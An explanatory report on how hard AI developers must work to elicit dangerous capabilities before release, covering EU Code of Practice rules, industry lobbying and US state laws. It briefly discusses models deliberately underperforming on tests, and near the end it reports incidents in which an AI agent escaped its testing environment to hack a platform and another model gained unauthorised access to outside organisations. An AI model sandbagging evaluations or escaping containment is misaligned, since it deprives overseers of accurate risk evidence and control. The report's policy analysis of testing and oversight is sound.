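# Release delays and compliance burden as objections to mandatory elicitation effort in AI testing

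## What is elicitation effort, and why would anyone mandate a minimum?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run these tests before release, sometimes with outside testers, and use the results to decide whether to launch a model, add safeguards or hold it back. The score depends on both the model and how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the most a model can do in a test, through better prompts, tools, longer runs or further training. Elicitation effort is the time, staff, computing power and model access used for this work. Some laws, codes and proposals would require a minimum amount of it. The main disputes have been over the European Union's Code of Practice for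 general-purpose AI (the Code), whose safety chapter dates from July 2025, and over bills in California, New York and Illinois.

Testers can't safely let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises where success should correlate with the dangerous skill. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to enable serious cyberattacks, uses "capture the flag" challenges as its example. In these challenges, the solver has to find a secret string hidden in a target system, and a computer can check the answer instantly. The developer picks a threshold, ideally after measuring how people of different skill levels do on the same challenges without the model. A score below the threshold then supports the claim that the model would not turn an amateur into a competent attacker.

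That inference only works if the score reflects what the model can do.

### One model, four scores

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer tests a model on 50 capture-the-flag challenges. The developer has decided that a model that solves 20 or more needs extra safeguards before release.

The testers begin by pasting each challenge into a prompt and accepting a single answer. The model can't run code or look at the target system, so it works from the description alone and solves 6 challenges.

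Next they give the model a command line, a live copy of the target, and a scaffold, which is a program that feeds results back to the model and lets it take another step. When a command is wrong, the model now gets an error message and can correct itself, and it solves 14.

That 14 comes from 12 challenges the model solves every time and another 20 on which it has a one-in-ten chance each, which add about 2 to the score on a single attempt. It never solves the remaining 18. If the testers allow ten attempts at each challenge, the chance of at least one success on an uncertain challenge is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so those 20 challenges add about 13 and the total rises to 25. The model is no better at any individual attempt, but an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked may lose very little by failing nine times first.

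Finally, the testers fine-tune the model, training it further on worked solutions to similar challenges. This can teach it techniques it used poorly before. It can also remove the model's trained habit of refusing such requests, since an automatic grader would count refusals as inability. The model now solves some of the 18 previously hopeless challenges, and its score is 33.

A developer who stopped after either of the first two steps would have reported that the model was well under the threshold. This is under-elicitation, in which testing shows less capability than a determined user could later draw out.

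In practice, extra effort doesn't always raise scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) increased the amount of text that models could process per task and let them resubmit answers. The larger budgets raised scores on cybersecurity and mathematics tests but barely changed them on a medical one. When scores stay flat, the model may have reached its limit, or the testers may have chosen the wrong kind of help. The experiments also suggest that a fixed budget can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, so a level of effort that was adequate two years ago may not be adequate now.

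*Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends several rounds of work on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, until testers see no more spurious failures (failures with an easily fixable cause, such as a misused tool) and further work brings diminishing returns. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, designed its own guidelines so that a small, experienced team could hopefully carry them out within a month. It describes the work as labour-intensive and warns that the result may still underestimate what the model can do.

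### Why a low score proves less than a high one

If a model breaks into the target system during a test, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a set-up that works. The model's score depends on the prompts, tools, number of attempts and training used, and a release decision should depend on the highest score that any relevant user could reach after launch. Testers try only a handful of set-ups, so their best result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that an outsider with a better scaffold, more computing power or different hunches about the model's strengths can exceed the developer's own score.

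The bound depends on testers counting only real successes, which they sometimes fail to do. When Riegler and colleagues sent 225 attack prompts to the model Claude Sonnet 4, an automated judge scored 40% of the attacks as successful, but a human reader found usable harmful content in none. The judge had given credit for neatly structured refusals. The bound also applies to what the model can do, which may be more than a given customer can get from it. A developer that fine-tunes a model in testing but sells it only through a filtered online service without fine-tuning may record a higher score than its customers could. That extra capability still matters if someone steals the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model.

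How much is a low score worth, then? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to calculate it. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure turns up harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model's risk is acceptable. If the testers run the procedure n times, independently, and find nothing, they should multiply their odds that the model is dangerous by

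((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Kaur's illustrative values show how much the evidence from a clean result can differ between tests. If a skilled campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 finds no harm, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A clean result on a fixed list of 520 prompts multiplies those odds by only 0.77, if a dangerous model would respond harmfully to one prompt in a thousand and an acceptable one to one in two thousand. Someone who started at fifty-fifty would put the chance of danger at 10% after the campaign and at about 44% after the list. It would take roughly 4,400 such prompts to match the single campaign. If a procedure is as likely to produce "harm" from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one, q₁ equals q₀, and a clean result gives no information, however often the testers repeat the procedure.

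A score of 14 out of 50 should move a release decision very little if the testing team spent only an afternoon on it. If the team had tried tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning, and had watched the score level off at 14, the result would be decent evidence that the model lacks the capability, though still not proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. No minimum level of effort would change that, but a minimum could make a low score stronger evidence.

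A developer whose model scores low can address the remaining doubt in several ways. It can leave a gap between the score and the danger threshold. METR (2024) suggests this safety margin because the developer may later improve the model, and so may malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they have stolen the weights. The developer can also keep control of the model after launch, so that monitoring can catch what testing missed. Developers who publish their weights give up that option, and Riegler and colleagues conclude that elicitation for those models has to happen before release. The right amount of effort also depends on the attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* accepts limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers and asks for state-of-the-art work for more capable ones, but concedes that a government might have private training data that no tester can match.

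People outside the company often can't tell which kind of low score they are looking at. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation methods that eight developers reported for a recent model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described techniques such as tool use and repeated attempts, although for some techniques OpenAI did not specify which evaluations had used them. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned", so readers can't tell whether those five did the work without reporting it. Testers may also have reasons to test less rigorously. *Safety case template for frontier AI* notes that its own argument could fail if commercial pressure leads testers to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

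### What a rule could require

The mildest response is to require developers to disclose their elicitation effort. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim without its elicitation settings is a claim about only one test configuration, and they propose a 13-item reporting checklist for academic papers. A similar requirement for developers would let readers discount a weak test, but it would not prevent one. The developer in the invented example could publish its score of 6, state that it had allowed one attempt and no tools, and still comply when it launched the model.

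A mandated minimum would rule that out. It is a legal or quasi-legal requirement to put at least a stated amount of effort into elicitation, or to meet a stated standard for it, before release. "Quasi-legal" covers the Code, which is voluntary. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says companies have a strong incentive to sign it, because EU regulators will presume that signatories who adhere to it comply with the AI Act.

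Minimums come in two forms, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. An input rule sets the resources a developer must put into testing, such as a number of working days, a number of qualified staff or an amount of computing power. An inspector can verify compliance from calendars, payrolls and usage logs. But the invented developer could satisfy a twenty-day rule by repeating its single-attempt test for twenty days, and would still report something close to 6.

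An outcome rule sets what testing must achieve, such as drawing out as much as a capable attacker could. If a criminal gang could get the model to solve 25 challenges, a test that stops at 14 breaks the rule even if it took a year, and a test that reaches 25 in three days complies. Someone therefore has to establish what the gang could do. Attackers don't publish their methods, and a developer and a regulator could disagree about them in good faith. The Code, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, contains both kinds of wording. Signatories are to match the elicitation abilities of relevant misusers, and the text gives 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time.

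### Three objections and a counter-claim

Developers object that a minimum would hold up releases. Elicitation takes time, much of it can only begin once the model is nearly finished, and a bad result late in the process may mean another round. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, favour wider access for outside testers but accept that longer testing periods tie up developers' staff and could interfere with release schedules. Opponents say that each week of delay keeps a better model from users and gives competitors under looser rules a chance to get ahead.

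Another objection is that a mandatory minimum would burden small companies more than large ones. A serious evaluation needs specialists in fields such as virology or network security, engineers to build scaffolds, and a large computing budget, and the cost does not shrink in proportion to the developer's revenue. The biggest companies already employ such teams. A smaller rival, with less money, would have to recruit one or hire outside evaluators. Critics conclude that a rule aimed at the most powerful developers would protect them from competition.

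Another objection is that a mandatory minimum would add paperwork without improving knowledge of the model. If a rule specifies a number of days or a list of techniques, managers have a reason to aim for those, whether or not they are the best way to find a dangerous capability. Testing methods also change faster than legal texts, so a developer could end up documenting last year's techniques for a regulator when its experts would rather be trying new ones.

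Supporters of a minimum argue that a developer that cuts its testing short keeps the benefit of an earlier launch, while most of the loss from any attack the model helps someone carry out falls on the victims and on the public services that deal with the damage. Economists call such a loss an externality, and typically predict that a company weighing only its own gains and losses will test less than would be best for society. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that tests for longer falls behind rivals that don't. Supporters say a minimum that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage.

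## What does the EU Code require, and what did industry object to?

The EU's Code comes close to the minimum that supporters want, although it binds only the companies that sign it. It supplements the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These companies must evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find, but the Act leaves most of the detail open. The European Commission appointed outside experts to fill it in. After three drafts and nine months, they delivered *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text with a statement from the drafters.

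### The elicitation standard

Appendix 3 of the chapter, on model evaluations, requires signatories to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must use techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deliberately underperforming, such as scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and more computing power at test time. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of such models accept as best. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are just as weak.

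Under that general standard, the Code sets two more concrete requirements. Signatories must match the elicitation of the misusers in their own risk scenarios. They must also match the way they expect people to use the model, including the tools and scaffolds in products they plan to build around it. Suppose the invented developer from the previous section intends to sell its model inside a coding product that runs commands. The single-answer test that scored 6 would then breach the expected-use requirement, whatever attackers might do. The test with tools that scored 14 would meet that requirement, though it could still fall short of what a relevant attacker could do.

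The developer largely determines who the relevant attacker is. Signatories write their own risk scenarios, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate", so a company whose scenarios include only amateurs has to match only amateurs' skills. The Code is much more specific about protecting model weights, where it describes outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It has no comparable description of the people whose elicitation skills testers must match.

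The main check on a lenient choice is the Model Report, which signatories send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe how the company elicited the model and what resources the testers had. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can be enough to show that a model kept refusing or that its tools were broken. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin for under-elicitation.

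### Staff, access and twenty business days

The Code is looser about resources, mostly requiring that they be "adequate" without setting a headcount or number of processor-hours. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for. Indications of this are a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Companies must give the teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version with the fewest safeguards. Teams must also get adequate staffing, enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and engineers who can fix the bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score.

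Signatories commit to giving teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations competently, as appropriate for the risk and for the method and its novelty. The one figure appears in an example, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that repeats an established test on a slightly altered model could therefore finish in eight days and comply, if that were enough time to do it competently. A developer trying out a new way to measure help with biological weapons might need forty days, and would then fail to comply if it stopped at twenty.

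The twenty-day example still works as a default that a company can depart from if it can justify doing so. If a company spends six days testing a new flagship model, officials will want to know why that model falls outside "most". Whether twenty days of testing delays a launch depends on how much other work can go on at the same time.

The same figure appears in the rules on external evaluators. Signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model, and they must look for them early. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company could run that call while the model is still in training, so it would be wrong to add the two figures together and get a 40-day wait.

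External evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Like the internal team, they are entitled to adequate access, information and time. After launch, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

### The exits

A company can skip external evaluators, both before and after launch, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must raise no risk scenario materially different from those of the reference model. It must also score no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill, apart from negligible or harmless differences.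 Finally, the company must know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk.

A small, cheap version of an existing model might well qualify for the exemption, but a developer would struggle to claim it for a flagship that it advertises as its most capable yet. Developers that use the exemption must still test internally and meet the elicitation standard. The exemption's weak point is its rule for older models, which allows a model that nobody ever tested to the Code's standard to serve as the reference, as long as there is no other reason to think it unsafe.

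The other way to avoid external testing is to look for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The company must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the gap in its Model Report. This exemption may be getting harder to use. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, experts from 19 organisations attended a workshop on how the AI Office should score evaluators' qualifications and independence. Those organisations may not be qualified or available, but officials will know of them when a company reports that it found nobody.

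Two further provisions leave the testing standard in place. The first requires signatories to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. These tests can be automated and needn't follow Appendix 3, but signatories must still complete a full assessment before launch. That assessment can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The second provision lets small and medium-sized companies write less detailed reports, use simpler management structures and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, but it doesn't reduce the elicitation they must do.

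A company can launch a model before delivering its full Model Report if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The full report can then be up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, so it must still test the model first.

### What the companies asked for

The first draft of the Code already included external testing, as The Decoder reported in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Developers spent the following months trying to make it optional. Three of their submissions are in the German parliament's public lobby register. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* is a joint paper by several model providers. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI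 Code of Practice* are unsigned. The joint paper and the unsigned paper on the second draft share a passage on trade secrets word for word, so they shouldn't count as independent sources.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objected to the expectation that companies would commit a specific percentage of their engineering hours. It argued that this would lock in current methods when companies should be developing better ones, including automated testing, and asked for more "outcome-oriented" measures. The final text contains no percentage, so industry won this point, but the result may be more demanding than a fixed quota of hours, because matching a relevant attacker gets harder as attackers improve.

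Much of the argument about time was over how often companies would have to repeat their work. The joint paper called six-monthly re-runs of evaluations overly burdensome and proposed that material changes to the model trigger them instead. It also proposed removing the separate review of a company's adherence to its own safety framework or, failing that, cutting it from twice a year to once. On both points, the final Code is close to what the companies asked for. It requires a framework review every year, or sooner if a company has reason to think the framework is failing. It keeps a six-monthly update of the Model Report for each company's most capable models, but the update isn't required if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month.

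The joint paper also questioned whether developers that had already dealt with the risks during training needed a separate assessment before deployment. The drafters conceded less on this point. They kept the full assessment before launch but allowed companies to reuse earlier parts of it.

The two sides were further apart on external testing. The joint paper proposed that outside assessment be optional, and encouraged only where a company lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself and also couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* added that a mandate would go beyond the law, because a recital of the AI Act lets providers choose internal or external testing. It also argued that there were few expert assessors and no settled standards for judging their quality. This second argument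 seems stronger, since requiring companies to hire assessors when so few exist leads to either delays or poor tests.

The final Code requires external testing by default, but its exemptions closely follow the companies' arguments. A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model adds no risk, or if it searched properly for one and found nobody. The drafters refused to exempt a company merely for having enough experts of its own. In-house expertise doesn't address the worry that commercial pressure makes testers go easy on a model.

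Industry used its strongest language about access. Drafts had asked for "grey-box" and "white-box" access, meaning that evaluators could see some or all of a model's internal workings. The joint paper called this a "red line", citing risks to security and intellectual property, and wanted to limit outsiders to an API, through which they send prompts and receive answers. That limit would have restricted elicitation directly, because testers with only an ordinary API may be unable to switch off refusals or fine-tune the model. The final text still lists access to internal activations and to versions with fewer safeguards, but qualifies this with "as appropriate" and a duty to consider security. The companies also wanted to decide whether results became public. The Code leaves that decision to evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality agreements, and after launch a developer can normally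 delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

Smaller requests had mixed results. The unsigned paper on the third draft objected to a detailed assessment of each model four weeks after the company first notified the Commission, when training would often be unfinished. Under the final Code, companies must have a confirmed safety framework by then and report model-specific findings at launch. The paper also proposed dropping formal credentials for testing staff, arguing that good evaluation teams draw on people with varied backgrounds. The drafters kept the PhD, but only as one of several indications that staff are qualified.

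In these three papers, the companies object more to paperwork than to delay. They hardly mention launch dates, but they say again and again that documentation and repeated assessments would divert safety staff from more useful work. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and none of the papers estimates how many hours the Code would take up.

### The drafters' reply

The third draft, released in March 2025, partly answered these objections. In the introduction to *Commitments Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs explained that they had dropped key performance indicators, the detailed yardsticks attached to each measure, and had "sharpened" the reporting commitments in exchange. They told readers to expect no indicators in the final version. The third draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. The European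 Commission offered model providers dedicated workshops on the third draft, which gave companies plenty of opportunity to press their case.

In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They accepted one industry complaint, the joint paper's warning that more and more models would cross the 10²⁵ threshold, and said the number could soon reach hundreds. They had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a fast way to contest it. They considered the burden of the testing duties reasonable only for companies at the frontier.

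### Who signed

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned in July 2025 that steps that slow approvals, departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the same month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. That was also the theme of the lobbying papers, and it is an objection to the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the elicitation standard, and complained that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached.

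A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show compliance by other appropriate methods. Meta therefore still has to evaluate any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market and persuade the AI Office that its own approach is good enough.

### Enforcement since August 2026

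The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, as scheduled. The EU postponed other parts of the Act through amendments called the AI Omnibus. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products in August 2028. Neither change affects the testing of frontier models. The more than 180 signatories mentioned in the same report signed a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. The safety chapter appears unchanged since July 2025. Its drafters had suggested a review about every two years.

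Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a regulation that took effect days later, on 10 August, and sets out how providers must give the Commission access to their models and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help. The AI Office can therefore test an elicitation claim directly by running its own evaluation and seeing whether the model scores higher than the developer reported.

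So far, the only reported steps are requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Euractiv that the questions covered external evaluators' access to models, security, and the monitoring of models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that ignores a request faces a second one and then a fine.

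OpenAI and Anthropic have had the most attention because of incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the office's authority. If they are right, officials could probably demand the results of a pre-release evaluation but would have little say over how a company contains the model while running it. This gap would matter because the regime asks for more aggressive elicitation.

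By late November the Commission had asked both companies further questions, including how they had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. The signatories point out that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. Verification would require staff, and the Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

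## What do US laws and bills require, and what was removed from them?

No US state has enacted anything like the Code's elicitation standard. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier AI, but all three let developers decide how hard to test. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a model. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside party each year to check that they have done so. Two pending bills would require more. The federal FRONTIER Act would have a regulator set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and California's AB 1 would require a risk assessment before release.

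| Measure | Status | What it asks of testing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | A written safety protocol before training; an early draft asked developers to rule out hazardous capabilities |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed in September 2025 | Publish an approach to testing, follow it and disclose the results |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed in December 2025, with agreed amendments | Much the same as SB 53 |
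| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed in July 2026 | The same, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026 | A yearly compliance audit; for the biggest developers, a licensed verifier who judges whether their safeguards are adequate |
| AB 1 (California) | Introduced in December 2026 | A risk assessment before internal use and before release, with evaluators assigned by the state |

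### SB 1047 and its veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 originally set a very demanding standard. An early draft, preserved in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, they had to be able to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one.

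This outcome rule was hard to satisfy because failed tests only put a lower bound on what a model can do. The timing made it harder, because there is no model to elicit before training, so a developer would have had to argue from smaller or older models.

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed in 2024, dropped the determination. It still required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training began and to be able to shut the model down fully and promptly. The shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of the bill, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. None of the later state bills the comparison covered included such a requirement.

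Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* quotes his complaint that the bill imposed "stringent standards" on even the simplest things a large model does. He also worried that it would curtail innovation. In a passage that CSIS reproduces, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

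The argument about small models concerns which developers a law should cover and has little to do with how much testing they should do. Newsom still signed SB 53 a year later, although that law too applies only to models above a very high computing threshold, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The two bills differed more in how much they required of the companies they covered.

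### How SB 53 gained and lost an audit

In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener reminded an Assembly committee that the veto message also set up a working group on frontier models. The group's work contributed to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. According to CSIS, the report treats transparency as the key to progress on safety and proposes third-party model evaluations.

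Wiener's next bill, SB 53, initially did not require third-party audits. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added that requirement in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee unanimously approved the bill with the audits included, despite "renewed tech objections". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said developers would be "defining their own safety protocols", publishing them and then having to follow them.

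By September the bill no longer required audits, which would have started in 2030. In its analysis of the revised bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed this change first among the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Other cuts removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, and merged the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry.

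CSIS describes the removed provision as a duty to retain a third-party *evaluator*, which suggests someone who tests models, but the committee and Bloomberg Law both call it an audit. Given Bauer-Kahan's description of the bill, the auditor would probably have mainly checked whether developers had followed their own protocols. If so, California gave up an outside check on compliance with those protocols, but the bill had never required outside testing of what the models could do.

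Newsom signed California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, on 29 September 2025. It requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how the company approaches catastrophic risk, including how it draws on national and international standards and industry best practice. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

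The law still covers outside testing, but only requires developers to describe their use of it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the three state laws clause by clause, shows that the framework must explain the developer's approach to using third parties. The transparency report for each new model must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

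The reasoning behind this design is that companies know more than officials about how to test their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The report defends this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to rules that may not work. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Without people who can test a model independently, officials can do little more than compare a company's report with its own plan.

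### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost a similar provision. Its first version required third-party evaluation, which met "fierce opposition", according to CSIS. The State Senate approved the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. By then, developers no longer had to use outside evaluators, only to disclose whether they had. The first version's protections for whistleblowers were also removed.

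The governor had unusual control over the result. KPMG explains that a New York governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders before signing a bill. The governor then signs the original text, and the legislature takes up the agreed changes, called "chapter amendments", as a separate bill. Legislators introduced the RAISE amendments in January 2026 to bring much of the act into line with California's law.

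Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended RAISE Act as part of a template that California, New York and Illinois now share. New York kept some stricter terms, such as requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the comparison of the three laws includes no requirement that New York developers put more effort into testing than Californian ones.

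### What Illinois requires

Illinois enacted a measure that California had backed away from. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois law's main innovation is its third-party audit requirement, but sources disagree about what the auditors examine. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". CSIS counts the law among those that make third-party evaluation mandatory. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the third party audits the developer's compliance, and KPMG refers to "annual independent third-party compliance audits".

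The bill's text supports the second group. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to retain a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section covers the safety framework, the transparency reports and the related disclosures. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

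The rest of the provision resembles the rules for a financial audit. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

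The act entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It doesn't mention access to the model. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Someone checking records could work under those conditions, but a tester trying to elicit a dangerous capability would find it hard.

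Part of the confusion may come from two other passages that do concern outside testing. The developer must describe in its framework its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and state in its transparency report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. As in California, these are duties to describe and disclose. Another clause lets companies comply with Illinois law by following an approved federal regime, if that regime requires independent audits of their risk assessments. Even then, the auditor would be reviewing the company's own assessment.

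The invented developer from the first section shows how little this requires. Suppose it promises in its framework to give each new model one attempt at each of the 50 hacking challenges, with no tools. It does so, records a score of 6 and publishes a summary. An auditor who inspects the logs would find that the developer had kept its promise. If the developer had promised tools and ten attempts per challenge but stopped after one, the auditor would have a material deviation to report. Because the audit makes detailed promises more binding, it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

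A separate clause could discourage the weakest tests. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that cited its score of 6 as proof that its model couldn't help hackers might have trouble showing that the claim was reasonable. If it only published the score and the test conditions, it would probably not violate the clause. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the Illinois Attorney General can bring a case, and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

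The Illinois law's compliance audit also gives opponents little basis for complaining about release delays. It happens once a year, regardless of what the company is launching, and a developer can publish its transparency report on the same day as the model.

CSIS lists pending bills in two other states. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would make third-party evaluation mandatory but is not close to passing, and Massachusetts's S. 2630 would require only disclosure.

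### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The Trump administration has generally opposed new duties on AI developers, but in spring 2026 it briefly considered a form of pre-release review. That April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the White House was studying a possible order under which models with major security implications would go through a process and be released to the public only "after they've been proven safe".

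The order that President Trump signed in June was much weaker than that. According to CSIS, it set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to their models before deployment, and Roll Call described the result as voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Companies can decline to take part without breaking any rule, so the order sets no minimum requirement for testing.

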